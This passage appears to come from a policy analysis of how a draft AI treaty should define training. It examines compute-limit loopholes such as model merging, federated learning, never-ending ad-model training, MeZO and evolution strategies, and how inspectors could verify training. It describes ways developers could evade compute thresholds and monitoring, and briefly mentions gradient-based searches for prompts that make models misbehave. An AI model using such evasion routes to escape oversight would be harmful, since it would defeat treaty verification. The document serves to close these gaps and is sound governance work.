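A developer could use merging to get around the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Suppose it fine-tunes an old 70-billion-weight model nine times, each time starting from the original weights and training on a different subject with 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit. Merging the nine results takes about 10¹² operations and produces a model that draws on 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training. The European one-third rule has a similar gap, since merging uses far too little compute to make anyone a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos don't include merging in the four loopholes they analyse, although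 they name compression among the other techniques that need study.

### How much a merge adds

How serious this is depends on how much of the specialists' ability survives. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine fields, including algebra, chemistry and programming, from Qwen models with 500 million to 72 billion weights. They then tested 10,866 merged models. For models of a given size, the average loss after merging k specialists followed

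L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

where L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. If b is close to zero, adding a second specialist roughly halves the last term, while adding a ninth reduces it by only about a ninth. In the experiments, five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and six gave 90%.

The merged models performed nearly as well as one model fine-tuned on all the fields together, and merging them took a negligible number of chip-hours. That figure presumably leaves out the chip-hours spent training the specialist models, which a treaty would need to count.

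Merging works less well on models that nobody designed to be combined. Hitit and colleagues took four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, merged each set with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably helped, and merging all 12 versions improved average accuracy by about 1% over the base model. Two of the more elaborate methods made the models worse. The models merged with task arithmetic still beat the best of the 12 versions for three of the four base models.

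Many developers now merge saved copies of a model from a single training run. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six copies, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart. The final base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is also a merged copy, although merged and ordinary copies scored about the same by the end of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that other developers saw only small gains from merging and kept an unmerged copy.

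Merging can also replace some experiments. *MergeMix* (2026) describes merging specialist models to find a good mixture of training data. The draft treaty counts the trial runs in a large hyperparameter search, so a developer who tested merged models instead would report less compute.

### Searching for a recipe

A developer can merge models by a fixed recipe, such as equal shares, or search for the best one. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used a search to build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from the same 7-billion-weight base. Their recipe had two settings for each parent, six in all, which controlled how many of its changes from the base to keep and how strongly to apply them.

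An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of settings. It tested each merged model on 1,069 problems and used the scores to choose the next combinations. The researchers then tested the best model on 250 other problems:

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Better mathematics parent | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| Fixed recipe, TIES | 4.4% | 63.7% |
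| Fixed recipe, DARE with TIES | 35.2% | 66.3% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Evolved recipe | 52.0% | 70.5% |

Answers counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so correct solutions that the mathematics parent models wrote in English were marked wrong. Part of the gain from merging therefore came from making an existing skill work in Japanese. But fine-tuning a parent model on the same 1,069 problems worked less well, and it often damaged the model's general ability in Japanese.

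If each attempt took 500 tokens, the search used about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, all in forward passes. Training the Japanese parent's predecessor on 100 billion tokens of Japanese had earlier taken about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 560 times as much. Future searches may need even less compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial, can find comparable recipes with far fewer tests.

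The draft's phrase "other search/learning methods" seems to cover Sakana's search, because the algorithm looked for better weights by trial and error, even though it varied only six settings. A fixed recipe involves no such search. *Model Merging* (2026) also distinguishes fixed rules from merging as optimization, but many projects fall between the two, and it is hard to say how many trials make a search. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), developers merged three specialists for a company's own model and chose the proportions by testing a grid of values. In an example with fewer trials, from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a merge with shares of 25% and 75% solved 12 of 50 test tasks, one with 30% and 70% solved 5, and the first was kept.

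Fisher-weighted merging optimizes weights without running trials. It averages the parent models' weights, giving a weight more influence if changing it would affect its parent more. If two parents have the values 2 and 4 for a weight, with importances of 3 and 1, the merged value is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2.5. Because this formula is the exact solution to an optimization problem, an inspector could classify the merge as training even though an operator could describe it as a weighted average.

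Akiba and colleagues also combined models without changing the original weights. They searched for an order for passing text through layers from two models, along with scaling factors to help the layers work together. Combining their merged model with the Japanese parent in this way raised the mathematics score from 52.0% to 55.2%. The weight-update test would not cover the new order of layers, although a broad reading would include the scaling factors. The draft's wording covers both, because the order of the layers also specifies how information moves through the network.

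### Two possible repairs

One repair is to count a process as training only if it "optimizes" the weights, as the MIRI draft does. This excludes simple rounding, simple pruning and fixed-recipe merges. The other is to make a merged model inherit the compute of its parents:

| Operation | Changes weights? | Optimizes weights? | Compute used, in FLOP | Training total with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
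| Rounding 70 billion weights | Yes | No | 2 × 10¹¹ | Same as the original |
| Rounding with calibration data | Yes | Arguably | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | Almost the same |
| Setting small weights to zero | Yes | No | About 10¹¹ | Same as the original |
| Editing one fact | Yes | Yes | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | Almost the same |
| Merging nine specialists by a fixed recipe | Yes | No | About 10¹² | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Sakana's evolutionary merge | Yes | Yes | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | At least 4.2 × 10²¹ |

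The word "optimizes" makes the definition clearer, and it saves operators from asking whether a compressed copy counts as a new training run. With or without it, none of these operations reaches a limit, since they all use far less than 10²² FLOP. Inheritance, however, puts the nine merged specialists at eight times the post-training limit.

The rule suggested earlier for successive runs adds a run's compute to the compute already used to train its starting weights. A merge has several sets of starting weights and may not be a training run, so the rule needs to cover any model made from other models' weights.

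It must also count shared training only once. Suppose a developer trains a new base model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and fine-tunes two versions of it, using 4 × 10²² and 3 × 10²² FLOP. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the Strict Threshold only because the base model's training is counted twice. The correct total is 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Making the same mistake with A.X K2 would count most of its training six times.

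Counting each parent's compute in proportion to its share of the merge would be harder to apply. The shares in Sakana's best merge added up to nearly 2 instead of 1, and a developer could split a model's contribution among several small merges. Full inheritance is simpler but will often overstate a merged model's ability, because the gains diminish quickly. It could also put a hobbyist over the limit for combining two companies' public models on a home computer.

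For this reason, the treaty should probably not ban merging itself, which inspectors could rarely detect anyway. It could instead prohibit operators from running or further training a merged model on monitored chips if its inherited total is over the limit. The operator would have to declare the parents and the recipe so that inspectors could repeat the merge. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports a similar check on its merged model, in which samples of the weights were recalculated from the parents and had to match the stored file exactly.

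## Learning on phones and federated learning

For years, Google improved the models behind Gboard, its phone keyboard, by having many phones each train a copy of a model on their owners' typing and repeatedly averaging the results on a server. This method, called federated learning, is an obvious example of over-inclusion, because under the weight-update test every participating phone was training an AI. Advertising models that data centres retrain around the clock are a harder case, since they use far more computation.

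### How a federated round works

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* dates the first federated learning in Gboard to 2017. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describe how each round works:

1. The server picks hundreds or thousands of phones that are currently available.
2. Each phone downloads the latest version of the model.
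3. The phone takes gradient steps on its owner's typing, which never leaves the phone.
4. It uploads the resulting change in the weights.
5. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts the next round.

If a weight in the shared model is 3 and three phones send changes of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2, the average change is +0.1 and the new weight is 3.1.

A phone's update could reveal something its owner typed. Google therefore uses differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the finished model would look statistically much the same with or without any one person's data. First, the phone shrinks its change Δ if the overall size is above a limit C:

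Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

In simplified form, the server then adds noise with a standard deviation of zC to the sum of the changes, where z sets the strength of the protection. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a British English model trained with a C of 5 and a z of 7, for a standard deviation of 35. Divided among at least 6,500 phones, the noise is about 0.005 per weight, so large rounds can hide individuals' contributions without obscuring what the phones have learned. Two models were also trained with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

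The models had between 2.4 million and 6.4 million parameters and trained for 430 to 3,600 rounds on estimated populations of 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. Next-word prediction is a narrow skill, but in German the new model was 12.5% more accurate at it than the much simpler model it replaced.

### How much arithmetic the phones do

Suppose a million phones train a model with 10 million parameters, each on 10,000 tokens. By the 6ND rule, each phone performs 6 × 10⁷ × 10⁴ = 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and together they perform 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is about 1/17,000 of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP.

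Real runs can be larger. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. In total, 8.5 million different phones made 19.5 million contributions. Under the same assumptions about model size and tokens, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still only about 1/850 of the threshold.

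Preparing the training data could take more computation than training on the phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that synthetic data can improve Gboard's models. If a 10-billion-parameter model generated a billion tokens for this purpose, it would use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over thirty times as much as the million phones. Counting data generation would therefore change the total more than counting the phones' computation precisely, but the total would remain far below the threshold.

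If a treaty banned all weight updates, the owners of those 8.5 million phones would be taking part in a prohibited activity, and no inspectorate could enforce the ban. As with the student's digit-recognition model, the breadth of the weight-update test is a problem only if the treaty has no floor.

### Training leaves the phone

Google has since moved much of this training to its own servers. Daly and colleagues explain that computing gradients on phones limited model size and left Google dependent on when phones were available. During the Japanese run, 20.5 million available phones never received work, and another 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

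In the new system, phones encrypt and upload their training examples. The data can be decrypted only inside secure enclaves, protected parts of a server that run approved programs and hide their contents from the operator. Google has used the system to train models of up to 10 million parameters on as few as 14 machines. One English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and met a privacy limit three times as strict, while users typed as fast as before.

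This would also make inspection easier. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that Google has published the training program in a public log. A treaty inspector could read the same program without seeing what anyone typed. The log can leave out settings that the operator loads later, so the inspector might still have to ask for the model's size or the number of rounds. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current enclaves have security weaknesses.

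Large language models on phones have also mostly been trained elsewhere, with only inference on the device. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, explains how to add skills to the model with a LoRA adapter. The developer trains the adapter on a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or on a Linux machine with graphics chips, then puts the roughly 160-megabyte file on a server. The user's phone only downloads and loads it. Apple suggests at least 5,000 examples for a complex task. At 500 tokens per example, one pass through them takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the Monitored Threshold.

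Apple has dropped this feature. The last version of the training software does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems, and a reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support for adapters has ended.

Phones don't train such adapters themselves partly because their memory is limited. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes, according to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), and the language model must share that memory with the operating system and apps. The weights of one typical on-device model take 3.2 gigabytes even after compression to four bits, and training needs much more memory than inference.

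Their alternative is a second network that generates the adapter from examples of the user's writing. It condenses the examples into a list of numbers and turns that list into LoRA matrices. The developer trains this network once in a data centre, and the phone then needs only forward passes to produce a personal adapter. The weight-update test and the MIRI draft may classify this step differently, as they do other generated adapters, but the floor makes the difference unimportant in practice.

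### Advertising models that never stop training

Recommendation models predict which advertisement, video or product a person will respond to. Tastes and advertisements change daily, so companies keep training the models while they are in use. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system that trains on small batches and sends the new weights to its servers in real time. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes a model for the Chinese app Weixin that updates its weights whenever a user reacts to an advertisement. The model uses about 1.45 billion operations per prediction and handles 500,000 requests a second. If it trained on every request, using three times as many operations as a prediction, it would pass the Monitored Threshold in about 53 days.

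Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is much larger, and Meta (2025) describes it as the largest foundation model of its kind. Meta transfers knowledge from GEM to hundreds of smaller models. In one quarter, GEM raised the rate at which people acted on advertisements by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. The company notes that, unlike large language models, its foundation models receive "continuous online training".

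By August 2026, GEM was training on several thousand of the latest chips at 20% to 25% of their peak speed, and its total training compute had grown fourfold in a year, according to Meta (2026). Suppose that there are 4,000 chips, each only as fast as an H100, and that they run at 20% of peak speed. They would perform about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and pass the three limits in the MIRI draft as follows:

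| Limit | Time for GEM to pass it |
|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold, 10²² FLOP | 3.5 hours |
| Strict Post-training Threshold, 10²³ FLOP | 35 hours |
| Strict Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 days |

These times could be longer, because the continuous updates may need fewer chips than the main training, or shorter, because newer chips are faster than the H100. Either way, GEM could not keep training for long without an exception. If GEM existed before the agreement, the lower limit for post-training would apply.

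The treaty would restrict GEM, which is large, valuable and apparently harmless. A model that predicts clicks does not write software or plan experiments, however much computation it uses. A compute threshold high enough to exempt GEM would also allow language models as large as those the treaty is meant to stop. This problem comes from using compute as a proxy for danger rather than from the words "weight update", since the MIRI definition covers GEM just as clearly.

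### One run or a million

In each round of federated learning, a program on each phone changes the weights of its own copy of the model. The server then combines the results into one model, which is the starting point for the next round. Treating all the rounds as one training run matches how the model learns, and it follows from the rule that a merged model's compute includes the compute used to train its parent models. Otherwise, an operator could describe a round as thousands of small training runs, each far below any limit.

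How the computation is counted matters little for a keyboard but could matter for a language model. If 100 million phones each trained a shared 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval, though each phone would contribute only 1.8 × 10¹⁴. Phones can't do this yet, but computers with AI chips can. At the speed MIRI assumes, a thousand groups of sixteen H100s, each small enough to stay outside monitored facilities, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours if communication between them took no time. Real networks would slow them down, but counting each group's work as a separate run would still leave a serious gap in the treaty.

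Personal adapters that stay on their owners' phones are different, and each should keep its own total until somebody combines them.

The company that coordinates a federated run should report it, because the company chooses the model and the phones, while a phone's owner may not know the model's size or how many others took part. The company can estimate the total compute from the number of phones, the model's size and a cap on tokens per phone, so it doesn't need to read anyone's messages or see individual updates.

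### Four ways to narrow the limits

Drafters could limit the treaty's reach by compute, by hardware, by purpose or by the kind of model:

| Limit | Keyboard model trained on phones | GEM | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floor of 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight | Restricted | The floor may have to fall over time |
| Cluster floor of 16 H100s | Depends on how phones count | Restricted | Small clusters can train for months |
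| List of exempt uses | Exempt if listed | Exempt if listed | Developers may mislabel models |
| General-purpose models only | Disputable | Probably exempt | Generality is hard to judge in advance |

The compute floor exempts the most phone training with the least argument about purpose. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at a given scale considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, so the parties might later have to lower the floor. They could lower it a long way without affecting phones, since even a floor a hundred times lower, at 10²⁰ FLOP, would exempt the Japanese keyboard model.

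A cluster floor is easier to inspect than a compute floor, because counting chips doesn't require access to anyone's code. The MIRI draft already uses one to decide which chips must be in monitored facilities. But a cluster floor would be too loose to replace a compute floor, since sixteen H100s can pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. It could also cover phones by accident. The draft treats chips as a cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", and its definition of AI chips includes the neural processors found in phones. If each phone performed 5 trillion operations a second, a training round with 6,500 phones would have twice the capacity of sixteen H100s. The cluster rule should therefore exclude consumer devices, but the compute of any training run they share should still count.

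The two floors don't help ordinary recommendation research either. *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of advertising models, used 128 H100s and 30 billion examples for each design. At 20% of peak speed, those chips would pass the Monitored Threshold in less than five days.

Negotiators could add advertising to the exempt uses in the MIRI draft. But the chips that train GEM could also train a language model, and GEM's designers borrowed much of its architecture from language models. Inspectors would have to check the data and the outputs to confirm that a declared recommender was only a recommender. Every industry with a large model would also have a reason to lobby for its own exemption.

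Restricting the treaty to general-purpose models would exempt GEM without naming an industry. The European guidelines similarly exclude a large model that only transcribes speech. However, a keyboard model generates language, so its makers might still have to argue that it is narrow. The greater danger is that a model specialised for AI research or weapons design could escape the treaty because it isn't general-purpose. A developer could also claim in good faith that a training run would produce a narrow model, and be wrong.

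It is probably best to keep the compute floor for everyone and give large recommendation models supervised exceptions. Each exception should name the data and outputs it allows, and end if the model starts to generate text or act on its own. The rule about ending exceptions may soon matter, because Meta plans to train GEM on text, images, audio and video, enable it to reason at inference, and use it with agents to automate work for advertisers.

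## Defining training by backward passes or optimizer state

A treaty could define training by backward passes or optimizer state instead of by weight updates. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change, and optimizer state consists of the running averages that some optimizers keep for every weight. Both take up a lot of memory, and the backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in ordinary training. But some methods train a model without either, and researchers often run backward passes on models they don't intend to change.

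### What a backward pass and Adam add

Most developers of large language models train them with an optimizer called Adam or a close relative of it. Adam doesn't apply the latest gradient g directly. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

It then changes the weight by

w ← w − ηm / √v

The settings 0.9 and 0.999 are common, and the formula leaves out some small corrections. If a weight's recent gradients were all about −16, m is about −16 and √v is about 16, so the weight rises by about η. If they alternated between 16 and −16, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

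The averages m and v are the optimizer state. A common set-up for training stores eight times as many bytes per weight as inference does:

| What the computer stores for each weight | Inference | Training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | – | 2 bytes |
| A more precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | – | 4 bytes |
| Running average of the gradient | – | 4 bytes |
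| Running average of the squared gradient | – | 4 bytes |
| Total | 2 bytes | 16 bytes |

A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 140 gigabytes for inference, or two H100 chips, and 1,120 gigabytes for training, or fourteen. Training also has to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured the combined effect on OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning it with Adam took 12 times as much memory as running it. One A100 chip with 80 gigabytes could run a model with 30 billion weights but fine-tune only one with 2.7 billion.

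These ratios depend on the set-up, so a treaty could not sensibly define training by a fixed amount of memory per weight. The 1.2 terabytes that Hu and colleagues reported for training GPT-3 is about 7 bytes per weight. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits would cut the total in the table from 16 bytes to 10, and software can save more memory by recomputing activations when it needs them.

A definition that named the backward pass would still have advantages over the weight-update test. It would cover adapters, soft prompts and trained caches without any argument about what counts as a weight, because developers normally train all of them by passing the error back through a frozen model. It would exclude simple rounding and fixed-recipe merging, as well as the fast weights in Qwen models, because the delta rule calculates its gradient with a short formula inside the forward pass. Engineers can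 also usually point to the line of code that starts a backward pass.

Optimizer state is a weaker basis for defining training. Plain gradient descent, which trained the one-weight model at the start, keeps no running averages, so a definition based on them would exclude the simplest kind of training.

### Fine-tuning with two forward passes

The method that Malladi and colleagues introduced, MeZO, needs no backward pass. It belongs to a family called zeroth-order methods, which measure the loss at different weights and estimate the gradient from the differences. The estimate is

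ĝ = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε × z

where θ stands for all the weights, z is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and ε is a small number. In the one-weight model, w is 3 and the input 2 should give 10. With ε = 0.1 and z = 1, the loss is 14.44 at a weight of 3.1 and 17.64 at 2.9. The difference is −3.2, and dividing it by 0.2 gives −16, the same gradient that the backward pass found.

With more weights, the estimate becomes noisy, because it uses the slope in only one random direction. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (−16, 4). If the random direction z is (1, 1), the slope is −12 and the estimate is (−12, −12). If z is (1, −1), the slope is −20 and the estimate is (−20, 20). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, but their average is exactly (−16, 4).

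Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random seed, a number from which it can regenerate the same z whenever it needs to.
2. It adds εz to the weights and runs a forward pass to measure the loss.
3. It subtracts 2εz and measures the loss again.
4. It adds εz to restore the original weights.
5. It calculates the slope and moves the weights by −η × slope × z.

Because the program regenerates z each time instead of storing it, MeZO needs no more memory than inference. The starting seed and the slope from each step are enough to record a whole fine-tuning run. For a model with 66 billion weights and a run of 20,000 steps, this record takes up less than 0.1 megabytes, compared with 38 megabytes for a LoRA adapter. Anyone with the original model can use it to rebuild the fine-tuned one without the training data or any forward passes.

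Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on 1,000 examples for each of 11 language tasks. On seven of the tasks, the best version of MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning with Adam or beat it. On a reading-comprehension test, the score rose from 46.2 to 84.7 with MeZO and to 84.9 with Adam. The largest gap was on CB, a small test where MeZO reached 69.6 and Adam 83.9.

MeZO took 20,000 steps, while Adam took 625. If both methods used batches of eight examples with 400 tokens each, MeZO needed about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and Adam about 1.6 × 10¹⁷, a twentieth as much. Yet MeZO used half as many chip-hours on a model with 30 billion weights, because it ran on an eighth as many chips and each step was much faster. Malladi and colleagues warn that this reduction depends heavily on the software. Under a treaty that counts FLOP, training without a backward pass would use more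 of any compute limit, provided that the definition of training covers it.

Older theory suggested that such methods would slow down in proportion to the number of weights, making them impractical for a model with billions. Malladi and colleagues propose that, near a well-trained model, the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the slowdown depends on the number of those directions. They assume this property because measuring it in a large language model would take too much computation. MeZO also worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt similar to the pre-training text. MeZO is therefore a method for post-training, and these findings give little reason to expect that it could train a large model from random weights.

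*AdaMeZO* (2026) extends MeZO by imitating Adam's running averages without storing them. It scored 1.7 points higher than MeZO on average with a 1.3-billion-weight model. So even Adam-like training can run without keeping any optimizer state in memory.

### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

MeZO compares two versions of a model at each step. Evolution strategies compare many, and score them on complete answers. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the idea to every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, the program adds different random noise to the weights 30 times, has each altered model answer the same kind of questions, and scores the answers. It then updates the weights by

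θ ← θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀) / 30

where ε₁ to ε₃₀ are the lists of random noise, Z is each version's score relative to the group, and α sets the size of the step. For a single weight and three versions, suppose that the noise was 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and that the relative scores were 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The average of the products is 0.28, so the weight rises by 0.28α. It moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

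The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), and gave every method the same number of practice attempts:

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
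|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

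The average gain was 36.4 points with evolution strategies, 21.4 with GRPO and 17.9 with PPO. The researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run, trying only a small number of combinations, and used one fixed set for evolution strategies. Results from a single kind of arithmetic puzzle can't establish that evolution strategies are better in general, but they do show that a model can gain a lot of skill without a backward pass.

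In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for short answers. The model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it was trained with GRPO and the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak. This did not happen with evolution strategies, even without a penalty.

Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more altered versions per round on networks with only millions of weights. Qiu and colleagues don't know why 30 versions are enough for models with billions. If 30 versions of a 7-billion-weight model each answered 200 questions of 1,000 tokens in each round, 500 rounds would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/240 of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold.

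MeZO and evolution strategies both count as training under the weight-update test. The MIRI draft also covers them, along with Sakana's evolutionary search for a merge recipe, through the phrase "other search/learning methods". But almost all their computation is forward passes, so an operator could argue that the trials are inference, as with attempts in reinforcement learning. The rule suggested for those attempts should explicitly include trials of altered weights.

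### Backward passes that train nothing

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, routinely use backward passes to find which parts of an input mattered. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by weights of 3 and −1 and adds the results, giving 5. A backward pass from the output computes how fast the output changes with each input, which is 3 for the first and −1 for the second. Multiplying these rates by the inputs gives 6 and −1, the contribution of each input to the total of 5. The same procedure gives only approximate contributions in a large network, and in both cases it leaves the weights unchanged.

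Safety testers similarly use gradients to find wording that makes a model misbehave. Developers also use them to estimate each weight's importance, for example before a Fisher-weighted merge.

Computing gradients only for the input takes about as much computation per token as LoRA training, so most projects that do this would stay below the Monitored Threshold. But a laboratory that analysed a 70-billion-weight model on 40 billion tokens would need written approval from two governments' inspectors, even though its work would not change the model. There is no reason for a treaty motivated by concern about dangerous AI to put that burden on safety research.

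The definitions give different results for several of the cases so far:

| Workload | Runs a backward pass? | Stores optimizer state? | Optimizes stored numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent | Yes | No | Yes |
| MeZO | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | No | Yes |
| Finding which inputs mattered | Yes | No | No |
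| Merging by a fixed recipe | No | No | No |
| A conversation with a Qwen model | No | No | Yes, unless the treaty exempts fast weights |

### What inspectors could observe

An operation can be useful evidence of training even if it is a poor way to define training. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of possible verification methods as high, medium or low and estimate how long each would take to develop. They rate the method closest to the weight-update test, monitoring changes to the weights in a chip's memory, as medium and estimate that it would take less than three years. However, they say it is unclear how to build such a monitor or how reliable it would be. The monitor would also need to pick out the changes that matter, since a server overwrites the weights in memory whenever it switches from one approved model to another.

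Numerical precision gets a low rating because it is too unreliable to separate training from inference. Developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference.

Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that refuse to perform backward passes. They give this a low rating, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years, and say it "may be impossible". Backward and forward passes both consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a chip has no simple way to tell them apart. The restriction would probably require developers to use only approved software libraries. "Backward pass" describes a calculation's role in a program, so an inspector would usually need to see the program to recognise one.

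The direction of data flow is easier to describe. When a large model is spread across many chips, with early layers on some and later layers on others, inference sends activations from the early layers to the later ones, and a backward pass sends gradients the other way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that custom network equipment might be able to enforce one-way traffic. An interpretability study would send gradients backward just as training by backpropagation does, but MeZO would not.

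Baker and colleagues start from the operator's description of a training run and list properties that an inspector could check. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random. The inspector should be able to reproduce intermediate results and the optimizer's state. The size of the weight changes should not jump, the model should show memorization of its most recent training data, and its performance should improve roughly as scaling laws predict.

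They also describe how the code should be organised. One function runs the forward pass and calculates the loss, a second runs the backward pass, and a third applies an update rule of the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where g₁ to gᵢ are the gradients so far and u is a simple function. Plain gradient descent and Adam both fit this form. MeZO and evolution strategies don't, because they have no backward-pass function and their estimates would not match the true gradient.

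This checklist is sensible for the most common kind of training, but it would make a bad definition. Fine-tuning doesn't start from random weights. Baker and colleagues note that a random data order is incompatible with reinforcement learning that generates its data during training, and only partly feasible when the developer fixes the order in advance, as in curriculum training. The MIRI draft lists both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. An honest operator could therefore fail several of the checks while doing training that the treaty covers.

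### Separating the definition from the evidence

The treaty should list these operations as evidence of training, but still define training by whether a process optimizes stored numbers. The MIRI draft is already close to this, and drafters could remove any doubt that it covers MeZO and evolution strategies by adding "whether or not the process computes a gradient".

The main argument for naming an operation is certainty. An engineer knows whether a program runs a backward pass, but may be less sure whether it "optimizes" something. A presumption would provide most of that certainty without narrowing the definition:

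> A workload is presumed to be a training run if it runs backward passes through an AI, stores optimizer state for that AI, or repeatedly changes the AI's weights in memory, unless the operator shows that the workload does not optimize any stored numbers covered by this agreement.

The presumption should apply only to workloads above the Monitored Threshold. An interpretability laboratory could rebut it by showing that the model's hash was the same before and after the study and letting inspectors check that the saved results contained measurements and no trained adapter or cache. A service that switched between approved models could show that each new set of weights matched a registered copy.

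The presumption should work in only one direction. If inspectors find no backward passes or optimizer state, the operator should not be able to cite that as proof that no training took place.

The list of evidence should be in an annex that the treaty's technical body can amend, because training methods change faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. If training without backward passes became common, the technical body could add typical signs of it, such as repeated trials of slightly altered weights, without changing the treaty's definition of training.

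## Defining training by approved weights or by change in capability

The definitions so far describe training and permit everything else. Drafters could reverse this by listing the models that operators may run, so that nobody has to decide whether an unlisted workload is training. Alternatively, they could define training by its effect, counting any workload that makes an AI system more capable as training.

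### Plan A's list of approved models

The main example of an approved-weights list is in Plan A, the policy set out in *AI 2040*. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published this scenario in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A first allows only inference in monitored data centres, then later permits verified training. During the inference-only stage, operators may run only approved model weights with approved code. Any other workload on the data centres' chips is a violation, whether or not an engineer would call it training.

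The rule applies to data centres, not to people's own devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000.

The list has to cover code as well as weights, because a program can load an approved model and then train it. A treaty body could compute one hash, or fingerprint, from the weights and the code together.

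### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A fingerprint identifies what an operator is supposed to run, and inspectors can check what the chips actually ran by repeating some of the work. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes network taps, devices that intercept the data entering and leaving a group of chips. A check could work as follows:

1. The tap records the tokens in each request and answer.
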